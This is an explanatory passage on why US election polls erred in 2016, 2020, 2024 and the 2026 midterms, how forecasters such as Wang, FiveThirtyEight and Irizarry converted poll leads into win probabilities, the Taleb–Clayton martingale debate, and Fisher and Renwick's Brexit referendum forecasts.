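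Few other polls went wrong this way. In the 11 battleground polls whose raw data the committee could examine, the adjustments reduced the overstatement of Clinton by about two points on average. Geography had a smaller effect than maps of Trump's gains might suggest. In Michigan, the number of votes fell by 2% in the two most Democratic counties and rose by more than 8% in the most Republican ones, but the two Democratic counties' share of the state's vote fell only from 21.0% to 20.2%.

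Ballot order mattered even less. Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida printed Trump's name above Clinton's on every ballot, while pollsters usually vary the order in which they read the names. Coming first is worth about 0.3 points, according to one study that the committee cites. That could have decided Michigan, where Trump won by 0.2 points, but the average error in state polls was 10 to 20 times as large.

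### The shy Trump voter

In the battleground states, live telephone polls leaned towards Clinton by 1.6 points and online polls by 3.2. This is evidence against the common suspicion that some Trump supporters lied to pollsters out of embarrassment, which should have made polls with a human interviewer understate him more than polls that people completed alone.

Embarrassment about supporting Trump also should not have lowered other Republicans' poll numbers. Kennedy and colleagues checked 24 live telephone polls that asked about both the presidential race and a Senate race. On average, Trump did 1.4 points better than his polls, and the Republican Senate candidates did 1.3 points better than theirs. A shortage of Republicans in the samples, or a late swing to the whole party, would explain this better than voters' reluctance to admit they supported Trump.

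The best evidence for the idea that shy Trump voters hid their support from interviewers is an experiment by the polling firm Morning Consult, which randomly assigned likely voters to answer online or by telephone. Clinton led by 5 points by telephone and 3 online. The difference was too small to rule out chance, although it was statistically significant among well-educated and richer voters. Pew ran a similar experiment in early 2017 and found no difference on four questions about Trump. The committee concluded that shyness might have added at most a point or two to the error.

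Supporters of the theory could also point to the Trafalgar Group, the only pollster to project Trump victories in both Pennsylvania and Michigan. Trafalgar asked people how their neighbours would vote as well as how they would themselves, assuming that people would admit to having neighbours who liked Trump. But it also sampled people who hadn't voted for years, which could have produced the same result, and it overstated Trump's support in all six battleground states it polled.

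### Which way the next error would point

A forecaster in October 2016 could have known that state polls sometimes miss by several points and tend to miss in the same direction within a single election, but past elections did not show which direction to expect. State polls leaned towards the Republican by 1.9 points in 2000, towards the Democrat by 0.8 in 2004, and towards the Republican by 0.1 in 2008 and 2.3 in 2012. Kennedy and colleagues call the direction in any given year "tantamount to a coin flip". Correcting the 2016 state polls for the previous election's error would have added 2.3 points to Clinton's leads and increased the polls' lean towards her from 3.0 points to 5.3.

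### The repair that didn't work in 2020

Education weighting spread quickly after 2016. AAPOR appointed a second task force, under the political scientist Joshua Clinton, to examine the 2020 election, in which Joe Biden beat Trump. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues found in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* that 92% of the 317 state presidential polls that disclosed their weighting in the last two weeks of the campaign had weighted by education.

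The 2020 polls were still worse than those of 2016. National polls had an average error of 4.5 points, the largest in 40 years, and erred towards Biden by 3.9 points. The average error in state polls was 5.1 points, the same as in 2016, but their bias towards the Democrat had grown from 3.0 points to 4.3. The other explanations proposed for the 2016 miss did not account for this one either. People who decided in the last week split evenly, and Trump and Biden supporters who said they would vote were equally likely to do so. The polls overstated support for Democrats by even more in races for governor and the Senate, where respondents did not have to admit to supporting Trump.

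The task force's remaining explanation was nonresponse, meaning differences between the people who answer polls and the people who don't. Trump had told his supporters that polls were fake, and those who believed him may have stopped answering. A pollster could then have interviewed the right number of Republicans and people without degrees, but mostly the ones who liked Trump least. Weighting works only if the people a pollster reaches in each group resemble those it misses, and here they may not have. The task force could not confirm this, because nobody knows how the people who refused to take part voted.

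The 2020 result also weakens one of the reassuring findings about 2016. The first committee had looked for signs that polls were missing Trump's strongholds and found none. Counties that he won by at least 40 points held 13% of the population and supplied 13% of Pew's respondents and 16% of CNN's. But a poll can include enough people from Trump counties and still not represent the voters there. AAPOR later found that problem in the 2024 polls, which had too few Republicans relative to Democrats in Republican-leaning areas.

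### Better polls in 2024

In 2024, when Trump beat Kamala Harris, the polls improved. AAPOR's October 2025 report found an average error of 3.3 points across 611 polls from the last two weeks of races for president, governor and Congress. State presidential polls missed by 3.0 points, their best performance in a presidential year since 1944. The polls still leaned towards Democrats, for the third presidential election in a row.

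The table covers state presidential polls up to 2012 and polls for all offices from 2016, so the two halves are only roughly comparable.

| Year | Average error | Lean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.6 | Republican, 1.9 | Kennedy and colleagues |
| 2004 | 3.2 | Democratic, 0.8 | Kennedy and colleagues |
| 2008 | 3.4 | Republican, 0.1 | Kennedy and colleagues |
| 2012 | 3.5 | Republican, 2.3 | Kennedy and colleagues |
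| 2016 | 5.2 | Democratic, 3.1 | AAPOR |
| 2020 | 5.3 | Democratic, 4.6 | AAPOR |
| 2024 | 3.3 | Democratic, 2.7 | AAPOR |

In the midterm elections between these years, when Trump was not on the ballot, the lean was only 0.1 points towards Democrats in 2018 and 0.6 points towards Republicans in 2022.

Many pollsters had by then adopted a stronger correction than education. They asked people how they had voted in the last election and weighted the sample to match the actual result. Most people vote the same way twice, so this helps correct a sample with too few Trump voters. AAPOR found that the method could cut the average error considerably when done ideally, but that firms varied in how well they did it and no single method guaranteed accuracy. Pollsters still have to guess how the new electorate will differ from the old one. In 2024, turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and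 fell in counties that had backed Biden, which most pollsters failed to anticipate.

### The miss in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the polls erred the other way, underestimating Democrats. They correctly had the party winning the House of Representatives, but Rothschild (2026) reported in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that the final average on the site Silver Bulletin gave Democrats a lead of 8.9 points in the national House vote, when they were heading for about 13. Later counts put the lead nearer 14. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, compared polling averages with results in the House vote and in 27 Senate and governors' races, and also found that the polls correctly pointed to a Democratic victory but understated its size.

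The 2026 midterm polls missed by more than the 2016 polls on the national vote, but by less when individual races are included. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, the poll analyst G. Elliott Morris (2026) found that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points across individual races and the House vote. He ranked the miss fourth since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. In Georgia's Senate race, the polls understated the Democrat by almost 10 points. The final averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race, according to *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026).

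Pollsters may have overcorrected for missing Trump voters. Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote, and Rothschild asks whether such fixes helped cause the new error. Morris mostly blames the models pollsters use to decide who will vote, especially those that relied heavily on people's voting history. In Morris's own poll, weighted to match the 2024 result, adults as a whole had backed Trump by 1.5 points in 2024, but those who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had backed Harris by 5.2. Among people who actually voted, Harris voters also outnumbered Trump voters by about 5 points. The definite voters favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result.

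This is good evidence that one poll reached the right people, though it doesn't show that every firm's poll did. The choice of method mattered. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in up to six close Senate races. Average errors ranged from 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss above 5 points understated the Democrat.

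### Whether pollsters could have repaired the 2016 error

Pollsters could have fixed the education problem before the election. Research had shown since at least 2008 that graduates answer surveys more readily, and half of the national polls already adjusted for it. The New Hampshire pollsters had the data to do the same, since they made the correction afterwards with the same interviews. Their director, Andrew Smith, explained that they had not weighted by education because it had never made any difference before and their poll had consistently been the state's most accurate.

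Weighting can't correct for late movement, because it can't capture a decision that a voter hasn't made yet. The only remedy is to interview closer to election day. If the exit poll is right about Wisconsin, even a poll with a perfect sample there a week before the vote could have missed by around four points.

The polls' failure in 2020 makes it less likely that education and late deciders fully explain the 2016 miss, although weighting by education may still have helped in 2020. If Trump's keenest supporters were already avoiding pollsters in 2016, weighting by past vote might have partly corrected for their absence, but pollsters using that method would have had to predict the fall in African American turnout. Pollsters who made the equivalent prediction in 2026 often got it wrong.

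On the eve of the 2016 election, forecasters could use the size of past polling errors to judge how far off the polls might be. Clinton led by roughly three points in Pennsylvania and Michigan. A polling bias as large as the one in 2012, but in the opposite direction, would have cut those leads to less than a point.

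## How a poll lead becomes a probability of winning

The main American forecasters used nearly the same polls but gave Trump chances ranging from under 1% to 29%, mostly because they assumed different amounts of polling error.

### Dividing the lead by the error

The simplest model assumes that polls are as likely to miss in one direction as in the other, and that errors follow a bell curve, with small ones more common than large ones. The leader's chance is then:

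win probability = Φ(lead ÷ standard deviation of the error)

The standard deviation measures the typical size of the error. About two-thirds of errors are smaller than one standard deviation, and about 95% are smaller than two. Φ, the Greek letter phi, is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. Φ(0) is 50% because half the curve lies to the left of its middle. Φ(1), one standard deviation further right, is 84%, and Φ(2) is 98%. A leader loses only if the polls have overstated the lead by more than the whole lead, so Φ gives the total probability of all other errors, which is the leader's chance of winning.

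Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the lead equals two standard deviations and the candidate has a 98% chance of winning. A standard deviation of 2 points lowers the chance to 84%, and one of 4 points lowers it to 69%.

| Lead | Error of 1 point | Error of 2 points | Error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% | 60% |
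| 2 | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 93% | 77% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Small changes in the lead matter most when the race is close. Gelman's *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) gives the example of a 0.4-point shift in a candidate's share of the two-party vote. In 1996 such a shift would have left Bill Clinton a strong favourite against Bob Dole, but in recent close elections it can noticeably change the odds.

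A shift of 0.4 points in one candidate's share is a shift of 0.8 points in the lead, because the other candidate loses what the first one gains. The formula works with either shares or leads, as long as the lead and the error are measured the same way. A forecaster who divides a lead by the error in one candidate's share will be far too confident.

### The error that averaging does not remove

The statistician Rafael Irizarry divides polling error into three parts in his online textbook, rafalab's *Hierarchical Models*: each poll's sampling error, each firm's house effect, and the shared error of that election. Averaging shrinks only the first two. Combining all three means adding their squares:

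total error = √(each poll's own error² ÷ number of polls + shared error²)

A poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 3.2 points on the lead. Adding a typical house effect of 2.5 points, the figure used in Irizarry's simulations, brings its error to about 4 points. Averaging 20 such polls cuts that to 0.9 points, so a candidate with a 3-point lead looks almost certain to win. But if the polls also share an error of 3 points, the average's total error is 3.1 points and the candidate has an 83% chance of winning. Adding a thousand more polls would raise that chance only to 84%.

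When Irizarry applied this to the 2016 popular vote, a model with no shared error showed Clinton almost certain to win it. Adding a shared error of 3 points lowered her chance to 80%, close to FiveThirtyEight's 81.4%.

The size of the shared error is hard to estimate because each election supplies only one example of it, however many polls are taken. Forecasters have to look at how far the polling averages missed in past elections, and Irizarry puts the standard deviation of those misses at between 2 and 4 points. A candidate with a 2-point lead has an 84% chance of winning if the standard deviation is 2 points and a 69% chance if it is 4, so even forecasters who take shared error seriously can reasonably disagree.

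Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) compares the forecasters' mistake to that of banks that underestimated, before the financial crisis of 2007, the risk that many subprime borrowers would default together. In its example, Clinton leads a state by 3.5 points, and one model gives her a 70% chance of winning it while another gives her 99%. If the modellers had known that the polls overstated her lead by 4 points, they would have lowered those chances to 47% and 37%.

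That calculation relies on the direction of the error, which nobody knew before the vote. A forecaster who knew only that errors of 4 points were typical would have kept the 3.5-point lead and widened the range of possible results. On the same assumptions, that would have reduced Clinton's chance of winning from 99% to about 79%.

### Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin

Shared error also links the results in different states. On the morning of the election, FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the three results had been independent, his chance of winning all three would have been 0.211 × 0.230 × 0.165, or 0.8%. At the other extreme, if he could win Wisconsin only when he also won the other two, it would have been 16.5%.

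Barnett's estimate in the Chance article fell between those extremes. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had backed the same candidate in 10 of the previous 12 presidential elections, and Michigan had voted the same way all 10 times. Combining that record with FiveThirtyEight's figures gave Trump about a one-in-nine chance of winning all three states. The method is rough because 12 elections is a small sample and some were landslides in which most states voted for the same candidate.

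Trump needed only one of these three states to add to his 260 other electors, so the correlation between their results lowered his chances. If the results had been independent, he would have had a 49% chance of winning at least one. With the strongest possible correlation, he would have had only a 23% chance, because he would mostly have won or lost the three states together. Barnett's estimate of his chance of winning at least one is about one in three.

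The link helped Trump overall because the 260 electors weren't safe either. They included Florida and North Carolina, where Irizarry's polling averages had Clinton ahead by 0.1 and 0.9 points. Trump had to win several close states, which is unlikely if the polling errors in each state are independent, but much more likely if the polls are wrong in the same direction in all of them.

Irizarry's textbook shows how much a national forecast depends on whether polling errors are shared across states. He combined state polls from the last week of the campaign with the 2012 results and simulated the election 50,000 times. When he treated the states as independent, Trump won 0.3% of the simulations. When he added the same random error to every state in each simulation, drawn with a standard deviation of 3 points, Trump won 24%. Adding regional errors and allowing for more extreme misses brings the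 result close to FiveThirtyEight's 29%. Irizarry chose the 3 points after the election, but it is in the middle of the historical range, and any figure in that range would have raised Trump's chances far above 0.3%.

The choice of polls also affected the probability. Barnett ran a similar simulation with RealClearPolitics' averages, treating the states as independent and allowing only for sampling error, and Trump won 29% of the time. Those averages had Trump ahead in Florida, North Carolina and Nevada, which made it much easier for him to win. The 29% matches FiveThirtyEight's figure by coincidence, as Barnett acknowledges. A forecaster who added a shared error to the RealClearPolitics averages would probably have got closer to 50%.

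### Sam Wang's 99%

Wang's model for the Princeton Election Consortium summarized the race as one lead and one error. He took the median poll in each state and calculated the probability of every possible total of electoral votes. From this he worked out the "Meta-Margin", which is how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie in the Electoral College.

Princeton Election Consortium's *Sharpening the 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016) put the Meta-Margin at 5.5 points in Clinton's favour in August. Wang had assumed that opinion could drift by 6 points before the vote, the typical figure for campaigns since 1952. He cut this to 3 points because campaigns since 1996 had been steadier, and Clinton's chance of winning rose from 78% to 92% without any new polls. He thought the best objection was that 20.5% of voters were undecided or backing a third-party candidate,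 compared with 9.5% in 2012.

Two days before the election, the Meta-Margin had fallen to 2.6 points, but Clinton's estimated chance of winning had risen to 98–99%. The chance rose because Wang was now assuming an error of at most 0.8 points, as he explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* (Wang, 2016). He also used a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes large misses more likely than a bell curve does, but this made little difference because the assumed error was so small.

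Wang believed the error was small because, by his count, state polls had missed by only about 0.6 points over the last six presidential elections. He calculated that he would have to assume a 5-point error to be as uncertain as FiveThirtyEight, and he saw no precedent for an error that large working against the front-runner. The difference also mattered little for his purpose, which was to help readers decide where to volunteer and donate. He thought they would do more good in races for Congress whether Clinton's chance of winning was 91% or 99%.

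Wang also argued, less convincingly, that the Meta-Margin's movement from day to day would reveal the size of any error the states shared. Movement can reveal changes in opinion, but not an error that stays the same throughout the campaign. Wang later compared this kind of error to a scale that shows a weight when there is nothing on it. If you weighed yourself on such a scale every morning, you could see whether you were gaining weight, but not that every reading was off by the same amount.

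The model also used a smaller error as the election approached. In a December reply to a reader on the Princeton Election Consortium site (2016), Wang said that he had set the nationwide error at 3 points earlier in the campaign and programmed it to fall over time. That makes sense for changes of opinion, which have less time to happen as the vote gets nearer. But if pollsters are interviewing too many graduates, the resulting error does not shrink just because the election is closer.

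As the results came in, Wang admitted in *Looking ahead* (Wang, 2016) that he had misjudged the shared error "by a factor of five". Before the 2020 election, he told a New York Times reporter in an email, which the Princeton Election Consortium posted, that he had set this error below 1 point in 2016 and would now use 2 points. With 2 points, he said, Clinton's chance in 2016 would have been 68%, "which seems about right".

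That figure doesn't fit his own forecast. Wang's 93% for Clinton on election morning came from a Meta-Margin of 2.2 points and an assumed error that he had raised to 1.1. His 2020 post gives the 2016 Meta-Margin as 1.1 points. The table shows the win probability his fat-tailed curve produces for each combination.

| Figures used | Lead | Error | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's forecast on 8 November 2016 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 93% |
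| That lead with a 2-point error | 2.2 | 2 | 82% |
| That lead with a 4-point error | 2.2 | 4 | 69% |
| The figures in Wang's 2020 post | 1.1 | 2 | 69% |

The 2020 figures make sense if they refer to one side's share of the vote. A 2.2-point lead is 1.1 points of share, and a 2-point error in share is a 4-point error in the lead. His other estimates fit this reading. Five times 0.8 is 4, which matches the error of about 4 points he gave for FiveThirtyEight in December 2016. In his 2024 post for the Princeton Election Consortium, *A final snapshot and House prediction*, he put the 2016 error at about 1.5 points. Clinton needed Wisconsin and lost it by 0.8 points, so the Meta-Margin of 2.2 was off by about 3 points on the lead, or 1.5 on the share.

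Wang may also have misremembered, since 1.1 was the error in his final forecast. Either way, a 2-point error in the lead would have given Trump about an 18% chance, and it would have taken a 4-point error to give him the 32% that Wang's email implies.

### Why FiveThirtyEight was more cautious

After the vote, Silver wrote on FiveThirtyEight that its model had given Trump a better chance than most others mainly because it assumed that polls miss in the same direction, both within a state and across similar states. He based the size of the error on polling averages since 1972, a much longer record than the six elections that reassured Wang. Besides a national error, the model simulated errors limited to one region or one group of voters, such as a collapse in Clinton's support in the Midwest or a surge for Trump among white evangelicals.

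The regional errors mattered because Clinton's support was badly distributed for the Electoral College. Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had 80 electoral votes, and a Democrat who lost all six would lose the election even after winning Florida, North Carolina, Virginia, Colorado and Nevada. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump more than a 10% chance of winning the presidency while losing the popular vote, as he did. A model that shifted every state by the same amount could also produce that split, but it would not account for polling errors confined to the Midwest.

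Silver's other reason was the number of voters who hadn't settled on Clinton or Trump. They made up about 12% of the electorate in the final national polls, compared with 3% in 2012. If undecided voters split three to two, the lead moves by 2.4 points when they are 12% of the electorate and by 0.6 when they are 3%. This partly explains why FiveThirtyEight had been much surer about Obama, giving Romney only a 9% chance in 2012, according to *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (Irizarry, 2016).

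Wang had argued before the election that FiveThirtyEight's model had too many parts that had to be estimated. He thought the small uncertainties in each added up to a forecast that understated the leader's chances. This is a fair worry about complicated models, but FiveThirtyEight's error was in line with the historical record. Irizarry reports that the model had Clinton 3.6 points ahead in the popular vote. With that lead, an 81.4% chance of winning implies an error of about 4 points. Irizarry's historical range is 2 to 4 points, not including the extra uncertainty from undecided voters.

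Running the same calculation backwards shows how large an error each forecaster would have had to assume to get their published probability. The table gives these errors, based on a bell curve and a 2.2-point lead, which was Wang's final Meta-Margin.

| Forecast | Clinton's chance | Implied error on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 0.9 |
| HuffPost | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| Daily Kos | 92% | 1.6 |
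| The New York Times | 85% | 2.1 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 4.0 |

Forecasters disagreed about the size of Clinton's lead as well as how far to trust the polls. Drew Linzer, who built the Daily Kos model, wrote in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* that FiveThirtyEight had trusted the polls less, not read them as more favourable to Trump. That is mostly right, but Linzer's averages had Clinton 7 points ahead in Michigan, while FiveThirtyEight's had her about 4 ahead. Irizarry also found that FiveThirtyEight's adjustments had moved the polls about 1.5 points towards Trump on average. With an error of 4 points, a shift of that size in a close race changes the win probability by about 14 percentage points, so differences in the lead mattered.

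Linzer accepted that most forecasters, including himself, should have been less certain because unusually many voters were uncommitted. His model also used economic and political conditions, which in May had given Clinton only a 35% chance, but by the summer the polls outweighed them. HuffPost's model left such conditions out, which its forecaster, writing in HuffPost after the election, called "a deliberate choice I made to trust the polls". Several early forecasts by political scientists, based on the economy and on how rarely a party wins three terms in a row, had pointed to a close race or a Trump victory.

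### Taleb's argument for staying near 50%

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, objected to both the final forecasts and those made months before the vote. In *Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017), he complained about forecasters who gave Trump between 0.1% and 3%, and others whose forecasts jumped from 48% to 15%. He treats a probability as a price. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the candidate wins, known in finance as a binary option.

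A consistent forecaster's probabilities must not move in a predictable way. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a candidate wins. If the forecaster expects to give the candidate a 70% chance next week, the ticket is already worth 70 cents, and anyone who can buy it for 60 cents will profit on average. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give next week. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

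Taleb then applied a rule from option pricing that the more the vote might still move, the closer the probability should be to 50%. For example, if a candidate leads by 3 points and the lead typically moves by half a point a day, the movements over 150 days add up to a standard deviation of about 6 points. The formula then gives the candidate a 69% chance of winning, if polling error is ignored. With 10 days left, the standard deviation is 1.6 points and the chance is 97%. If opinion is twice as volatile, the chance with 150 days left is only 60%.

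From this Taleb concluded that in a volatile race, a forecast should stay near 50% and barely move until shortly before the vote. The mathematician Aubrey Clayton accepted only the first half of this. In *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (Clayton, 2019), he pointed out that volatility affects the lead as well as the remaining uncertainty. When opinion swings more, it may still move further before the vote, but the candidates have also had more chance to pull away from each other.

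Clayton's counterexample is a race that starts as a tie and drifts at random. Halfway through the campaign, the lead has had as much time to build up as it has left to change. Doubling the volatility doubles both the typical lead and the typical movement still to come, so their ratio stays the same. However volatile the polls are, the win probability at that point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, with a one-in-five chance of being above 90% or below 10%.

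So the range of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for Clinton, 55% to 85% over the last five months, does not show that the forecasts were inconsistent. Clayton also argued that if a forecaster starts from any coherent probability model and updates it properly, today's probability automatically equals the average the model expects for tomorrow's. People who think the forecast is wrong can bet against it, but they can't make a risk-free profit.

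Taleb and Dhruv Madeka replied in *All roads lead to quantitative finance* (Taleb and Madeka, 2019) that Taleb's paper never mentioned FiveThirtyEight and claimed only a "headwind" towards 50%, not that every forecast should be 50%. They also argued that, given today's lead, a trader cares only about future volatility. This is true, but Clayton had already conceded it, and it doesn't show that forecasts should hardly move.

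Their reply does contain a useful test. Suppose a trader sells tickets as the forecast rises above its starting point and buys as it falls below, in proportion to the distance. The trader's profit is the sum of the squares of all the forecast's movements, minus the square of the distance between the first forecast and the final result. A forecast that starts at 50% always ends 0.5 away, at 0 or 1, and the square of that distance is 0.25. If the squares of its movements add up to more than 0.25, the trader makes money whoever wins. Moving from 55% to 85% and back adds 0.18, so one such swing would pass the test, but several would not. Taleb and Madeka did not run this test on FiveThirtyEight's daily figures, although they said the problem with its forecast was abrupt changes over short periods rather than the five-month range.

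They may have a point, because real forecasters don't always update as Clayton's ideal forecaster does. Candidates usually gain in the polls after their party's convention and then lose some of the gain. Gelman noted in *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023) that a forecast breaks the rule if it follows the poll average through such predictable movements. Silver called FiveThirtyEight's polls-only model "notoriously aggressive" in following the latest polls.

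Clayton offered a better version of Taleb's criticism in Nautilus. A forecast stays steady if the forecaster assumes opinion will be more volatile than it has been so far. In 2016 that would have meant allowing for an event like Comey's letter even after months of fairly steady polls. As Gelman also saw, stable probabilities require a lot of uncertainty at the start, and nobody has a good rule for how much.

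The dispute was mainly about the months before the vote. By the last day, opinion has little time left to move, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly polling error. Clayton thought this error made elections a poor match for option pricing, because nobody can see a candidate's support the way traders can see a share's price. Taleb also objected to forecasts that turn an expected vote of 53–47 into odds of 98–2. By the basic formula, those odds require an error of about 3 points on the lead, which is within the historical range for national polls.

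### The models of 2020 and 2024

At the end of October 2020, FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden an 89% chance of winning and The Economist's model gave him 95% (Fortune, 2020). The Economist's figure was 96% the day before the vote. Wang had stopped publishing win probabilities and gave only the Meta-Margin.

In *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020), Gelman, who had helped build the Economist model behind that figure, discussed ways to lower it. Assuming more uncertainty about economic and political conditions would have lowered it only slightly. So would using different polls, since his forecast for Florida (51.5% of the two-party vote for Biden) was close to FiveThirtyEight's 50.9%. He could also allow for larger errors, though forecasters have little data on how often extreme errors happen. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, he showed that a lead three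 times the standard error gives a 99.9% chance of winning if errors follow a bell curve and 98% if they follow a fat-tailed one, although he thought the change would make less difference in the full model.

Taleb's idea of a probability as a price came up again in 2020, when Silver asked Gelman's colleague on the model to let him bet on Trump winning the popular vote at 100 to 1, or even 40 to 1. Gelman said he wouldn't be inclined to bet on Biden at 99 to 1, according to *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts* (2020). A forecaster who won't bet at the published odds presumably thinks the model leaves something out.

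Fortune calculated that Biden won Wisconsin by 0.6 points, when FiveThirtyEight had expected 8.3, and Pennsylvania by 1.2, when it had expected 4.7. He still won the election because he had started with a larger lead than Clinton. A lead of 4.7 points with a typical error of 4 points gives an 88% chance of winning, almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's figure. The Economist's 95% would require a typical error of about 3 points.

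In 2024 the race between Trump and Harris was nearly tied, and on 30 October the site, by then called 538, gave Trump a 52% chance of winning. It expected polls in competitive states to miss the lead by 3.8 points on average, according to Good Morning America's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away*. If the misses follow a bell curve, that average means a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, more than five times the error Wang had assumed two days before the 2016 vote. Silver, who had left the site and was publishing his own model, also told readers in Silver Bulletin's *Why Harris could beat her polls* that the polls would probably be wrong to some extent.

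When the lead is zero, the size of the error doesn't affect the win probability, because zero divided by any error is zero and Φ(0) is 50%, but it has a large effect on the likely margin of victory. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) quotes an analysis of the 538 model from just before the 2024 vote. The analysis found that Trump would win all seven swing states and 312 electors if the polls missed as they had in 2020, and that Harris would win all seven and 319 electors if the polls overstated him by 4 points everywhere. The model gave each candidate an even chance of beating the polls. In the election, Trump won all seven states and 312 electors.

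## The adjustment towards the status quo in referendum forecasts

The American models of 2016 treated the polls as equally likely to miss in either direction. Some British referendum models adjusted their forecasts towards Remain, because support for change had fallen short of its polls in many earlier referendums. Leave then did better than its polls, so the adjustment moved these forecasts the wrong way. The adjustment was fairly small, though, and the forecasters published enough detail for readers to work out its effect.

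### How Fisher and Renwick built their forecast

Stephen Fisher, co-author of the combined forecast, ran a separate model with Alan Renwick, a political scientist at University College London. They averaged the current polls, added the movement they expected before polling day and the gap they expected between the final polls and the result, and put a range around the total. They estimated both additions from more than 1,600 polls on 283 referendums in 41 democracies. For Brexit they used only the 848 polls on the 45 referendums that took place in the UK or concerned the EU.

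In *First Forecast for the Brexit Referendum*, Fisher and Renwick began with the six latest polls on 11 March 2016, all conducted online, which averaged 51% for Remain, excluding don't-knows. Telephone polls had Remain about 9 points higher, and nobody could tell which kind was right, so Fisher and Renwick aimed for the midpoint by adding 4.4 points to the online figures, which raised the average to 55%. They then added almost 3 more points based on past referendums, half for movement during the campaign and half because final polls tend to understate support for the status quo. They forecast 58% for Remain, give or take 14 points, with a 13% chance of a Leave win.

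The 13% follows from the other two numbers. In a bell curve, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so a range of ±14 points means a standard deviation of 14 ÷ 1.96, or 7.1 points. Leave could win only if Remain finished at least 8 points below the forecast, which is 8 ÷ 7.1 = 1.12 standard deviations. In a bell curve, 87% of results lie above that point, which leaves 13% for Leave.

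The same formula gives the effect of each correction. With neither, Remain would have been on 51% and Leave would have had a 44% chance of winning. Adjusting only for the historical swing to the status quo would have cut that chance to 29%, and correcting only for telephone polls would have cut it to 24%. So the guess about telephone polls lowered Leave's chance slightly more than the status quo adjustment did. A month later, in *Second forecast for the Brexit referendum*, Fisher and Renwick (2016) judged their telephone correction too large and switched to a more cautious way of estimating it.

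### From 87% to 51% and back to 64%

| Date in 2016 | Remain in the polls | Forecast for Remain | Range | Remain's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 55% | 58% | ±14 | 87% |
| 11 April | 52% | 54% | ±13 | 73% |
| Late May | 53% | 55% | ±12.5 | 79% |
| Start of June | 52% | 54% | ±12 | 73% |
| Second week of June | 51% | 53% | ±12 | 68% |
| 14 June | 49% | just over 50% | ±12 | 51% |
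| Eve of the vote | 51% | 52% | ±10 | 64% |

Most of the fall in April came from changes in the method. Fisher and Renwick estimated that only about one of the three points Remain lost in their average was a real change in opinion, and that the rest came from the smaller telephone correction. They also cut their expected gain during the campaign from 1.5 points to 0.5, because they now looked at the last 75 days of past campaigns rather than the last 105.

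On 14 June their polling average had Leave ahead for the first time, by 51% to 49%. The historical adjustment lifted Remain's expected share back over 50%, which gave Remain a 51% chance of winning. Without it, Leave would have had a 55% to 60% chance.

Fisher and Renwick (2016), in *A 50:50 forecast from the Historical Referendums and Polls based method*, gave a reason to doubt their own adjustment towards the status quo. Support for change usually falls during a campaign, but support for Leave had been rising for weeks. They had seen this before in "reversion point reversals", their term for cases where voters come to see change as the best way to keep what they like about the present. Talk of Turkey joining the EU might have had that effect, and the official Leave campaign was trying to produce it with the slogan "It's riskier to stay in". The model had a term for such reversals, but it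 expected a small gain for Remain, which suggests that Fisher and Renwick had not counted Brexit as one.

The other possibility was a repeat of Scotland in 2014, where support for independence rose until the end of the campaign and then slipped back. With nine days to go, they said nobody could know which pattern would follow.

Fisher and Renwick's *Final forecast from the Historical Referendums and Polls based method* added 1.5 points to Remain's polling average of 51%. Remain got 48.1%, which was 3.9 points below the forecast of 52% and less than one standard deviation away. Without the 1.5 points, Remain's chance of winning would have fallen from 64% to between 53% and 58%, depending on how the published figures were rounded, so Remain would still have been the favourite.

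Forecasters who added a historical swing to the final polls partly counted the same swing twice, because the pollsters' late changes of method had already raised Remain's share, by about two points on Curtice's estimate in The Conversation. How much they double-counted depends on whether pollsters in earlier referendums had made similar adjustments, which is hard to know.

### What happened in past referendums

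Politicians on both sides of the Brexit campaign assumed that nervous voters would stick with the status quo. *The UK's referendum on EU membership of June 2016* (Fisher and Renwick, 2018) gives this assumption as one reason Prime Minister David Cameron expected to win when he promised the vote.

The day before the referendum, Fisher and Renwick checked that assumption against 268 national referendums held in democracies since 1990, leaving out Switzerland. Change won a majority in 186 of them (69%). But many countries also require a minimum turnout or approval by a minimum share of all eligible voters, and change passed in only 106 of the 268 referendums (40%). In Italy in 1999, a proposal won 91.5% of the vote but failed because turnout was 49.6%, just short of the required half.

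Referendums that citizens forced by petition account for most of that gap. Of these 109 proposals, 76% won a majority but only 20% passed. Of the other 159 referendums, 65% won a majority and 52% passed.

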